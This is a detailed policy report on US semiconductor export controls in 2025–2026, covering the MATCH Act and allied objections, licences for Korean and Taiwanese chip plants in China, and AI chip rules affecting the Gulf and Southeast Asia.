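The plant ban covers any Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips. It also covers every plant belonging to SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the chipmaker Hua Hong, any Chinese toolmaker, and companies that have joint ventures or research agreements with them. The ban would therefore apply to a SMIC factory that makes only simple chips for cars. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, lawmakers want to cover whole companies because a chipmaker can buy equipment for an old plant and later move it to an advanced one.

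Suppliers could send these plants almost nothing, because the ban covers any foreign product with "more than zero percent" American content and any product containing a chip that was presumably designed or made with American technology. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip. It would therefore be close to impossible for toolmakers to escape the rule by removing American parts, the usual way around US controls.

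Existing factories in China that foreign companies own, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, are exempt from the machine ban.

### The deadline and what follows it

When the bill becomes law, US officials must immediately open talks with allied governments and, under both original bills, identify the machines and plants within 60 days. The allies have 150 days from enactment to adopt the machine ban and the plant ban or, in the Senate version, "policies that have the same practical effect".

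That phrase leaves the allies some choice of method. The Netherlands could meet much of the machine ban by refusing all export licences for immersion DUV machines. The plant ban is harder to imitate. The Dutch government would have to control a vast range of ordinary products just because SMIC or Huawei was the buyer, and EU law would require it to justify those controls.

American companies would face both bans after 150 days whatever the allies did. If an ally had not matched them, the Commerce Department would have to do three things:

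- claim jurisdiction over the covered machines exported from that country, or restrict the American components inside them
- require a licence for servicing in the covered plants and, under the original bills, refuse it
- forbid shipments from that country to those plants

BIS already has the power to do most of this and can use it as a bargaining threat. The bill would make using that power a duty. The House version would impose the controls unless officials certify that all the allies have complied. The Senate version would impose them for a given country only after officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially harm national security, which would give an administration more room to avoid a quarrel.

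Servicing is defined broadly and includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. A ban on new machines limits a Chinese factory's growth, while a servicing ban would also threaten its current output, because lithography machines need regular adjustment and replacement parts to stay accurate. According to IO+, critics of a servicing ban object that Chinese engineers might respond by taking the machines apart, modifying them and copying them.

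The substitute that Baumgartner offered in April gives the allies more time and the licensing officers more discretion.

| Provision | House bill, April 2 | Senate bill, April 13 | House substitute, April 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Single extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences for covered sales | Refused | Refused | Presumption of denial |
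| Servicing of covered plants | Licence refused | Licence refused | Licence required |
| Companies named for coverage of all their plants | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | The same five | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, where already restricted |
| Expiry | After 5 years | None | After 5 years |

If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, a 150-day deadline would fall at the end of May 2027 and a 240-day deadline at the end of August. If an ally complied later, the United States could lift its controls. If the ally then weakened its own rules, the United States would have to reimpose the controls within 60 days of finding that it had done so.

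### The defence bill in December 2026

Sponsors attached the MATCH Act to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year. As late as December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the proposal was too broad and expected that it might be delayed until the new year. The negotiated text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was released that evening. It includes MATCH Act provisions, according to Now Finance's *ASML警告美國擬議法案或進一步限制對中國設備銷售*.

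The House Rules Committee was due to take up the text on December 9, before final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to adopt the controls within days, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The package also contains measures against smuggling and against sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include them.

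The provisions were therefore close to passage but not yet law. ASML said their effect would depend on coordination between governments and on the final scope, starting date and enforcement guidance. The April texts are a good guide to how the mechanism would work, but its deadlines are less certain.

### The sponsors' argument about a level playing field

Supporters say the bill would make the rules fairer to American companies. Since October 2022, US rules have barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip plants, while ASML and Tokyo Electron have still been able to service many of the machines they sold. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) calls this difference an "allied gap". John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor who chairs the House committee on China, promised a "level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers" in Ripon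 Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership*. The bill has support from both parties. The Office of Rep. John Mannion, a Democrat, lists Senator Chuck Schumer among those leading the Senate version. Conservative groups, including American Compass, have also lobbied for chip controls in the defence bill. American Compass argues that China is exploiting the remaining gaps.

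The House substitute goes furthest in responding to the complaint. It would bar the Commerce Secretary from granting any extension that harmed American companies' technological lead over competitors in allied countries.

Trade data support part of this argument. Bonnet and colleagues found that other countries' machine exports to China rose even after the Dutch and Japanese controls began, which suggests that the gap was real. The argument fits Tokyo Electron best, because it competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research. It fits ASML poorly, because American companies gain no lithography sales when ASML loses them. They may even lose some sales of their own, since a Chinese factory that cannot get lithography machines has less use for new etching machines.

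The bill would equalise the burden by increasing it for everyone. The new bans would also cover part of the large business that Applied Materials, Lam and KLA still have in China. American toolmakers would benefit mainly because the sales they gave up could not go to a competitor.

IO+ reports that Dutch critics, in turn, consider Washington unfair for making exceptions for American companies, as when it let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

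The sponsors and ASML also disagree about how the sales affect Chinese competitors. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October that limiting sales would push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster. Moolenaar told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would use the machines to build up its industry and "ultimately push ASML and others out of the market" anyway. The record of Chinese toolmakers partly supports both views, since Beijing began its drive for self-sufficiency long before the controls, which seem to have sped it up.

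### ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from China

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. Sources give two figures for 2025, 27% and "nearly a third". The second comes from Politico, and *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives it as a share of revenue.

The figures probably differ because ASML reports regional sales in two ways. Its quarterly presentations give each region's share of machine sales, while its annual report gives the share of all sales, including servicing and upgrades. In 2024 China accounted for 41% of machine sales and 36% of total sales. The two figures for 2025 differ by about as much, so "nearly a third" is probably China's share of machine sales and 27% its share of total sales. The lower figure is the better measure of how much of the company's revenue was exposed.

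On either basis China's share has fallen since 2024, before any MATCH Act, largely because sales grew elsewhere. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026) reports that AI demand lifted sales to a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and net profit from €2.1 billion to €5 billion in a year. A fifth of sales at that level is about €2.3 billion a quarter. ASML could survive losing that revenue, but the loss would far exceed the usually cited $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in servicing. IO+ puts the total at risk at up to $9 billion a year, which implies that new machines make up at least five-sixths of it. The machine ban would therefore cost ASML more than the servicing ban, although the servicing ban would hurt Chinese factories sooner.

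Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch foreign trade minister, has said that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. That is a worst case, but it is plausible because the bill's general test for machines could cover so much. The main exception would be sales to the exempt foreign-owned factories.

Tokyo Electron depends on China more than ASML does. China provided about 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in the year to March 2024 and a little over 40%, or roughly ¥1 trillion, in the year to March 2025. China's share of ASML's total sales in 2024 was 36%, though ASML's financial year ends three months earlier. Some of Tokyo Electron's Chinese revenue comes from foreign-owned factories. Chinese companies already make competing etching and deposition machines, so US officials might find that some of Tokyo Electron's products don't meet the criteria for the machine ban. The plant ban would still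 stop the company from selling those products to SMIC or YMTC.

### The protests of late 2026

The Dutch objections have grown sharper since June, when Sjoerdsma visited Washington. According to *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026), he said at the time, "If cooperation becomes cooperation by force, that's undesirable from our point of view." Ministers, parliament and the EU also objected as the defence bill approached.

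- **November 18:** The Dutch foreign ministry told Politico that extraterritorial measures "are unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc reports. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) describes this as a formal rejection of the bill.
- **November 26:** Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions go "far, far too far", according to Quell.
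- **Early December:** Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that allies should agree export restrictions through consultation and should not impose them unilaterally.
- **December 2:** Prime Minister Rob Jetten's description of the restrictions as "extremely unwise", made beside French President Emmanuel Macron in Paris, appeared in the press. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) presents France and the Netherlands as joining forces.
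- **December 3:** The Hague Insider reported that the Dutch parliament had written to Congress, warning that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect.
- **December 5:** The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Jetten would appeal to Congress directly.
- **December 9:** Sjoerdsma was on his way back to Washington, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026).

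The Dutch government says it shares the American concern about military use. It objects mainly because it believes each country should set its own export rules. This position would be consistent with tighter Dutch controls, as long as the government adopted them itself.

Japan has been much less prominent in this dispute. IO+ names Tokyo Electron, Canon and Nikon as companies that the bill could affect, but reports no protest from the Japanese government. This is weak evidence that Japan agrees, since a government that depends on American military protection may prefer to object in private. The public evidence of strain in late 2026 therefore comes from European statements.

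Beijing has tried to use the dispute to its advantage. In the state newspaper Global Times, Zhang (2026), *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, describes ASML as caught in a "strategic dilemma" that American pressure created. China has also adopted decrees that threaten to penalize foreign companies for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so it could punish ASML for obeying American restrictions.

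### Whether the Netherlands and Japan have withheld cooperation

The Netherlands has kept tightening its controls and Japan has kept its 2023 controls in place, which suggests that American pressure has not damaged their cooperation on export controls. The Dutch government blocked EUV in 2019, restricted the better DUV machines in 2023, added two older models in 2024 and extended its list again in 2025. Around the end of 2023 it also partly revoked a licence under which ASML was shipping DUV machines to China. Sjoerdsma signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI and chip supply chains, during the June 2026 visit on which he complained of force.

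The Netherlands and Japan have shown modest signs of resistance. The Netherlands eventually signed Pax Silica, but according to van Gerven it held off until the EU was on board. More importantly, neither country has agreed to ban all immersion DUV sales to China or to end servicing there, despite years of American requests. If they had, Congress would have little reason to pass the MATCH Act.

ASML and Tokyo Electron have a lot of revenue at stake, and the Dutch and Japanese governments would need legal powers they do not clearly have. The governments might have refused even a polite request for these reasons, so resentment of American methods probably does not explain the refusal. It is better evidence of a limit to what these governments will give up than that earlier controls had already damaged relations.

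The Dutch tightening doesn't prove that American pressure is harmless, either, because a government may comply out of fear of something worse. Each Dutch step from 2023 onwards came after American requests or an American rule. The 2024 measure on ASML's older models combined compliance with self-protection, since it restricted exports further and also moved licensing back to the Dutch government.

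The Dutch government had dealt with Washington over ASML largely on its own until late 2026, when it sought support from Paris and Brussels and lobbied Congress in public against the bill. Quell reports that the cabinet was also preparing for the bill to pass. By December 9, the Netherlands had not withdrawn its cooperation with the United States. To do so, it might, for example, stop sharing licensing information or ask the EU to use its blocking statute, a law under which the EU can forbid European companies to obey particular foreign measures.

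## South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers with factories in China

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC are more exposed to US restrictions than ASML, because they own chip plants in China that need American machines and spare parts. ASML's own factories would keep running even if it lost all its Chinese customers. The United States also depends on these companies. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, and SK Hynix had 56.4% of the world market for high-bandwidth memory in early 2026, according to Herald Corp, a Korean news publisher.

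The dispute centres on four of the factories that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers have in China. Two make NAND flash for data storage, and one makes DRAM, the working memory of computers.

| Plant | Owner | Product | Share of the owner's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND | 35–40% of its NAND output |
| Wuxi | SK Hynix | DRAM | About 40% of its DRAM output |
| Dalian | SK Hynix | NAND | About 20% of its NAND output |
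| Nanjing | TSMC | Logic chips, 16-nanometre and older | 2.4% of its 2024 revenue |

The figures for the Korean chipmakers are outside estimates. The Xi'an figure comes from Particle News' *U.S. Pulls Chip-Tool Waivers for Samsung and SK Hynix in China*, the Wuxi figure from the website PolicyRisk, and the Dalian figure from an October 2023 Reuters report. TSMC published its own figure, which appears in Deccan Chronicle's *US Grants TSMC Annual Licence To Import US Chipmaking Tools into China*.

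SK Hynix had 29.1% of world DRAM sales in early 2026. If its Wuxi factory makes 40% of the company's DRAM, the factory supplies about a tenth of the world's DRAM, though its share by value is probably lower because it makes older types. Closing it would raise memory prices for American buyers too, which gives SK Hynix some bargaining power in Washington. TSMC, by contrast, has little of its own business at stake in Nanjing.

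### From validated end-user status to yearly licences

BIS created validated end-user status in 2007. Under it, a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and other agencies reviews the plant, instead of the usual licence check on each supplier, and decides which items the plant may receive. Any supplier can then ship those items without a licence.

The October 2022 controls covered Korean and Taiwanese plants in China as well as Chinese-owned ones, but Washington gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC one-year waivers. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security widened the range of goods that Samsung and SK Hynix could receive as validated end users (*Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, 2023). SK Hynix could then bring in American equipment indefinitely, according to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment,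 Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026). EUV machines remained off limits. TSMC's Nanjing plant received validated end-user status in 2024.

The Trump administration called this arrangement a "Biden-era loophole". In late August 2025 it announced it would remove Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants from the programme, including the Dalian plant, which was still listed under its former owner, Intel. heise's *Fab in China* reports that TSMC's Nanjing plant then lost its status too. All the withdrawals took effect on December 31, 2025.

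In *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security expected that revoking the Korean plants' authorizations would add 1,000 licence applications a year. At about half an hour each, the paperwork would take only 495 hours. Waiting for decisions would be the larger burden, since one missing part can stop a production line. Jie (2025), in *South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout*, reported fears of disrupted production.

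Washington avoided most of that disruption by approving a year's supplies at once. Samsung and SK Hynix had their licences by December 30, 2025, the day before the old status ended (Reuters, *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*). TSMC also received one, and said its suppliers would not need "individual vendor licenses" (Jin and Lee, 2025, *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China*).

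The yearly licences kept the main convenience of the old status, but they expire, limit quantities and exclude equipment for expanding a plant or upgrading its technology. The last condition could do the most damage over time. Memory makers cut costs by fitting more data on each wafer, in NAND mostly by stacking more layers, which requires new etching and deposition machines. A plant that cannot upgrade keeps working but gradually becomes too expensive to compete.

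The ban on upgrades does not seem to be absolute. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that both companies were raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027. In October, Kommersant relayed a Reuters report that they were modernising the plants to make more advanced memory (*Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов*, 2026). Samsung confirmed its upgrade and said it was working closely with Washington. The companies may be using equipment from before 2026 or from outside the United States, or BIS may be accepting some improvements as part of normal operation.

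SK Hynix was still negotiating its 2027 licence in early November 2026, so it was planning the next year's production without knowing which machines it could import. The delay is not a sign of refusal, because the 2026 licences also came late.

### Dalian and the New York plants

SK Hynix also wanted to expand, and asked for licences to fill an empty cleanroom, the dust-free hall where chips are made, with American machines at its second Dalian plant. Its US subsidiary Solidigm planned to spend the extra income from Dalian on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, costing about $45 billion and perhaps $100 billion over time. Solidigm made that project conditional on the Dalian licences.

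According to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters story, Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seemed enthusiastic about the New York plants, but Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, maintained that American tools should not expand or upgrade capacity in China. SK Hynix replied that it was only equipping an existing room. That distinction matters little to the control's purpose, since new machines add as much output in an empty room as in a new building. The Treasury Department, which would also have had to waive its limits on investment in China, waited for the Commerce Department to decide.

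On December 4, 2026, Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* reported that Solidigm had abandoned the New York site. The US had still not granted the Dalian licences. A spokesperson for New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, blamed the Trump administration, though Hochul, a Democrat, has a political reason to do so.

The licences were probably not the only cause. One of Reuters' sources also cited the weakening NAND market. Prices fell across all product lines in November, and TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027. SK Hynix had already shelved a plan to raise money by listing Solidigm's shares. The 35% federal tax credit for chip factories was also due to expire at the end of the year. It could have been worth up to $15.8 billion on a $45 billion investment, so a delay of a few weeks might have been very expensive. Solidigm says it is still considering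 sites around the world.

This is nonetheless the clearest case in which an export control worked against another US aim, bringing chip production home. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) argues that Washington is imposing heavy costs on the companies whose investment it needs. Defenders of the control can answer that granting the licences would have shown every foreign chipmaker that it could get an exemption by promising to build a factory in the US.

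### The limits on high-bandwidth memory

The December 2024 rules reached memory that the Korean companies make at home. They cover any stack with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which is the speed at which the stack delivers data divided by the area of its package. A typical stack of HBM2E, a type already several years old, delivers 460 gigabytes per second from about 110 square millimetres:

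460 ÷ 110 ≈ 4.2.

That is twice the limit. BIS said that every type then in production exceeded it. The limit applies to South Korean factories through the foreign direct product rule.

The rule applies to memory stacks sold separately. Stacks already mounted beside a processor are subject to the rules for that processor, so Korean memory could still enter China inside Nvidia's H20. Chinese designers such as Huawei, which need separate stacks for their own chips, lost their legal supply.

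Samsung had the most to lose. A source told Reuters in August 2024 that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from high-bandwidth memory in the first half of that year. Micron put the world market for such memory at about $16 billion in 2024. If Samsung had roughly 40% of it, the Chinese business was worth

$16 billion × 40% × 30% ≈ $1.9 billion a year,

or between 2% and 3% of the sales of Samsung's chip division. This is probably an upper estimate for a normal year, because Chinese companies were stockpiling before the expected ban.

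Operating profit at Samsung's chip division fell to 1.1 trillion won in the first quarter of 2025, from 1.9 trillion a year earlier. Samsung attributed the fall partly to lower memory prices and partly to weaker sales of high-bandwidth memory, which it blamed on export controls and on customers waiting for an improved version.

SK Hynix sold most of its high-bandwidth memory to Nvidia and hardly suffered. Its operating profit in the same quarter rose 158% to 7.4 trillion won. Samsung could not simply sell its memory to Nvidia instead, because Nvidia had not yet approved Samsung's newest type.

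### Washington's request over Micron

Korean chipmakers can also gain when an American competitor loses Chinese business. In April 2023, while Beijing was reviewing Micron, the Financial Times reported that the White House had asked South Korea to urge Samsung and SK Hynix not to increase their sales to China to fill the gap if Beijing banned Micron's products. Washington wanted to make it harder for Beijing to punish an American company.

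In May, Beijing barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. South Korea's vice trade minister, Jang Young-jin, then said that South Korean chipmakers would decide for themselves whether to take orders that would have gone to Micron, so Seoul neither promised to restrain them nor encouraged them.

The two companies had good reason to want the business because memory prices had collapsed and both were making large losses, but they had to be careful because their waivers for American machines were due to expire that October. Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House committee on China, urged the Commerce Department to prevent foreign memory makers from using their US licences to replace Micron. BIS still gave the companies the wider, open-ended authorisation in October. There are no public figures for how much of Micron's business they took or turned down.

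By late 2025 Micron was preparing to stop selling server chips to data centres in China. A year later, Shaik (2026) reported in *Chinese tech giants seek 10-year memory chip contracts with Samsung* that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance wanted decade-long supply agreements for their AI servers. Having one fewer large supplier weakened their bargaining position with Samsung, but memory was scarce everywhere, so they might have sought long contracts even with Micron in the market. ITIF's model, which gives South Korean companies the largest share of lost American sales, also assumes they have the capacity to fill the orders. Chinese competitors gain too, and in NAND the Korean companies face growing competition from YMTC.

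### What Seoul and Taipei can control themselves

Jang's answer partly reflected the limits of South Korean law. Under the Foreign Trade Act, exporters need permission to sell "strategic items", most of which are drawn from international lists such as Wassenaar's. The government can also block exports of unlisted goods that might contribute to weapons. Ordinary memory chips for a Chinese data centre fall into neither category, so officials could press Samsung to refuse such an order but would struggle to forbid the sale.

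Seoul has stronger powers over know-how. A separate law on industrial technology designates advanced DRAM and NAND processes as "national core technologies", which companies can't transfer abroad without getting approval from the government or notifying it. The government can block the transfer. Prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with taking DRAM technology to CXMT. South Korea has its own commercial motive for protecting this technology, since CXMT competes directly with the country's largest exporters.

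Taiwan's controls are closer to the American ones. Exporters need a permit for "strategic high-tech commodities", and the government keeps a list of foreign organisations that cannot receive them without its approval. In June 2025 it added 601 organisations, including Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries. The government also screens investment in China. It approved TSMC's Nanjing plant in 2016 on the condition that the technology there stay behind what TSMC used in Taiwan.

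Taiwan's June 2025 listing changed little for TSMC, which already needed an American licence to supply Huawei. It mattered more for smaller Taiwanese suppliers of materials and equipment. Bloomberg had reported in 2023 that Taiwanese contractors were helping to build chip plants linked to Huawei in southern China. American pressure may have encouraged the listing, but Taiwan also has its own reason to limit China's access to technology, because China threatens it with force.

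Neither the South Korean nor the Taiwanese government had done enough to satisfy Washington by December 2024. That month's foreign direct product rule exempted Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan, so Korean and Taiwanese toolmakers came directly under American law.

### Bargaining more than estrangement

Taiwan has mostly aligned itself with US policy. South Korea has not adopted broad chip controls of its own against China, but its companies have obeyed the American ones and bargained over their plants there, and Washington has repeatedly given them enough to keep operating. Each side needs something from the other, which helps explain why their disputes have ended in temporary licences rather than an open break like the Dutch one.

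This bargaining is strained. SK Hynix bought the Dalian business under a 2020 deal, before the controls existed, and Washington has since repeatedly changed the terms on which the company can use the plant. According to Lee, Global Times has used the New York case to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. So far the chipmakers have responded by lobbying for licences. It would be a stronger sign of estrangement if they equipped their plants with Chinese machines to escape American rules, or if Seoul refused to help enforce those rules.

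Much of the wider tension with Washington has causes other than export controls. In 2025, for example, the Trump administration demanded $350 billion of South Korean investment in return for lower tariffs. The timing of the yearly licences suggests that they were not simply a reward for a trade deal. TSMC received its licence at almost the same time as the Korean companies, although South Korea had settled its tariff terms in November 2025 and Taiwan did not conclude its deal until January 2026. In the New York case, however, the investment and export-control disputes cannot be fully separated, because Solidigm itself made an American investment depend on an export licence.

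## AI chip limits and supply offers for partner countries

Most countries buy AI chips but have no chip industry for the US to restrict. US controls still affect them because Chinese companies can end up using chips sold to countries such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. The US government has tried capping each country's purchases, negotiating supply deals one at a time and, since November 2026, requiring licences for five countries it considers risky.

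### How Chinese companies use American chips abroad

One way chips may reach China is through resale. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips to China. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) puts the shipments that allegedly reached Chinese firms through Megaspeed's subsidiaries at over $7.5 billion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials raided its local subsidiary and found server racks without processors, which suggests that the chips had never been installed there.

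A Chinese company can also buy chips through a foreign subsidiary. In May 2026, BIS (2026) stated in guidance that such purchases had needed a licence since November 2023, wherever the subsidiary was. Companies had some reason to doubt this, because the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licensing scheme, which BIS then announced it would not enforce. According to Quartz (2026), the issue was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to get high-end processors.

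The third route is renting computing power abroad. A Chinese developer sends its data to a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, trains a model there and downloads the result. No chip crosses a border, so controls on shipments do not stop this arrangement. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that data centres could legally sell computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent until November 2026.

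Renting is the hardest of these for Washington and a partner government to agree on. Smuggling usually breaks the host country's laws too, so both governments want to stop it. But a Chinese tenant is a lawful customer, and the host country loses income from rent and electricity if that tenant leaves. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, attributes part of the region's appeal to its professed neutrality, which let Chinese customers use American chips there.

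### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before it left office. The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), revised the controls on AI chips and added a control on the trained parameters of the most advanced closed AI models. It required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with terms that depended on the buyer's country.

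| Group | Members | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 countries and territories, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including Poland, Switzerland, Singapore, India and the Gulf states | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran and others | Licences normally refused |

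At about 15,800 TPP for an H100, the middle group's cap came to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

over three years. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year did not count towards it. A government could double its country's cap by signing a security agreement with Washington, and companies that passed a security review could get much larger allowances of their own. American cloud companies also faced limits. Those with the broadest permission could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one country of the middle group.

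For certain transactions, even buyers in closely allied countries had to promise not to pass the chips on to countries outside the group or rent out their computing power there, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. For shipments above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive that promise before the first chip left.

The middle group contained 17 of the EU's 27 members, several of them NATO allies. On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that the EU was a partner and not a security risk. The grouping also divided the EU's single market. A company in Germany can normally send a server to its Polish branch as freely as to Munich, but the American rule would have treated the shipment to Poland as a re-export to a capped country. Nvidia and Oracle also protested, warning that capped countries would buy from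 China instead.

Companies had until mid-May 2025, 120 days, to comply, according to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, citing harm to relations with dozens of countries as one reason.

The caps never took effect, so they provide no evidence on whether capped countries would have bought Chinese chips. But the European objections are good evidence of how the caps affected relations with partners, because they concerned the caps specifically and came before the tariff disputes of 2025, which make later complaints about Washington harder to interpret.

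### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration preferred to bargain with individual countries. Gulf buyers had needed licences since October 2023, partly because US officials feared that chips would be diverted to China. In May 2025 President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and announced large AI projects, including a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned power capacity of five gigawatts.

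Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there. In return, the Emirates promised to invest in American data centres and to tighten their own rules against chip diversion.

The licences came slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. That was about a third of the 100,000 a year reported for G42. If each chip counts as one B300 processor, with a TPP of about 56,000, each company's allowance was nearly 2 billion TPP, about two and a half times the Diffusion Rule's default cap of 790 million for a whole country over three years. Under the rule, G42 could also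 have applied for a company allowance on top of the country cap.

The Gulf deals are evidence that chip controls can draw partners closer to the United States as well as push them away. G42 removed Huawei equipment from its systems under American pressure before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. It did so because it wanted American chips and capital, and Washington had that influence partly because it could refuse the chip licences. However, few other countries can offer investments on the Gulf's scale, so the same bargain may not be open to others.

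### The rule of November 2026

BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. The same day, it introduced two new licence requirements, which it had announced three days earlier. Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

The two requirements overlap but have different triggers.

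| | Country licence | Data-centre licence |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil | Worldwide |
| What triggers it | Any shipment of covered AI chips | Chips for a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country |
| Main exemption | Buyers with US headquarters or a US parent, with monthly reports to BIS | Recommendation systems for online shops and social media |

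The data-centre limit is low. In H100-class chips it comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760.

About 215 of the newer B300 chips reach the limit, or three of Nvidia's standard racks of 72. The servers for 760 H100s draw roughly one megawatt of power. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, an average of about 200 each (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Almost any data centre that trains large models for a Chinese customer will therefore exceed the limit.

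The limit also applies across "linked" data centres that share resources as one system, so operators cannot avoid it by splitting work between buildings. A change of use needs a licence as well, such as when a company imports chips for a local customer and later rents them to a Chinese one. Morrison Foerster adds that the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply, so a controlled chip remains subject to the rule even inside a server made abroad.

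Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The text also contains statements about the legality of earlier rentals that the law firm calls "contestable". Operators in Johor and Singapore could face penalties if those rentals were unlawful, but if they were lawful, Washington is ending a legitimate business.

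BIS put the five countries on the list because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), Commerce will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions, further licence rules or Entity List designations. These threats are a reason to be cautious about the polite official responses that followed.

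### How the five governments responded

**Malaysia** has the most at stake and has cooperated most visibly. It began requiring permits for exports and transshipments of American AI chips in July 2025. Two days after the US announced the new rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), a Reuters story. Johari also wanted Washington to clarify the licences and said Malaysia had not yet received evidence that its data centre tenants had illegally re-exported chips. On November 24 the US put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist. Malaysia's trade ministry then had operators told not to host, serve or lease space to them.

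On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by US companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But he said Malaysia would reject any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets. His statement concerns chips made in Malaysia, while the November rule mainly covers chips that data centres there import. It is therefore better evidence of how far Malaysia will go in its wider negotiations with Washington than of an exemption from the new licences.

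**Singapore's** ministries said they did not condone companies that used Singapore to get round other countries' export controls, and that they were exploring "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) reports that the digital minister, Josephine Teo, raised this with the US deputy secretary of state. The week before, Singapore's home affairs ministry had complained that American agencies gave it little help with its own Megaspeed investigation.

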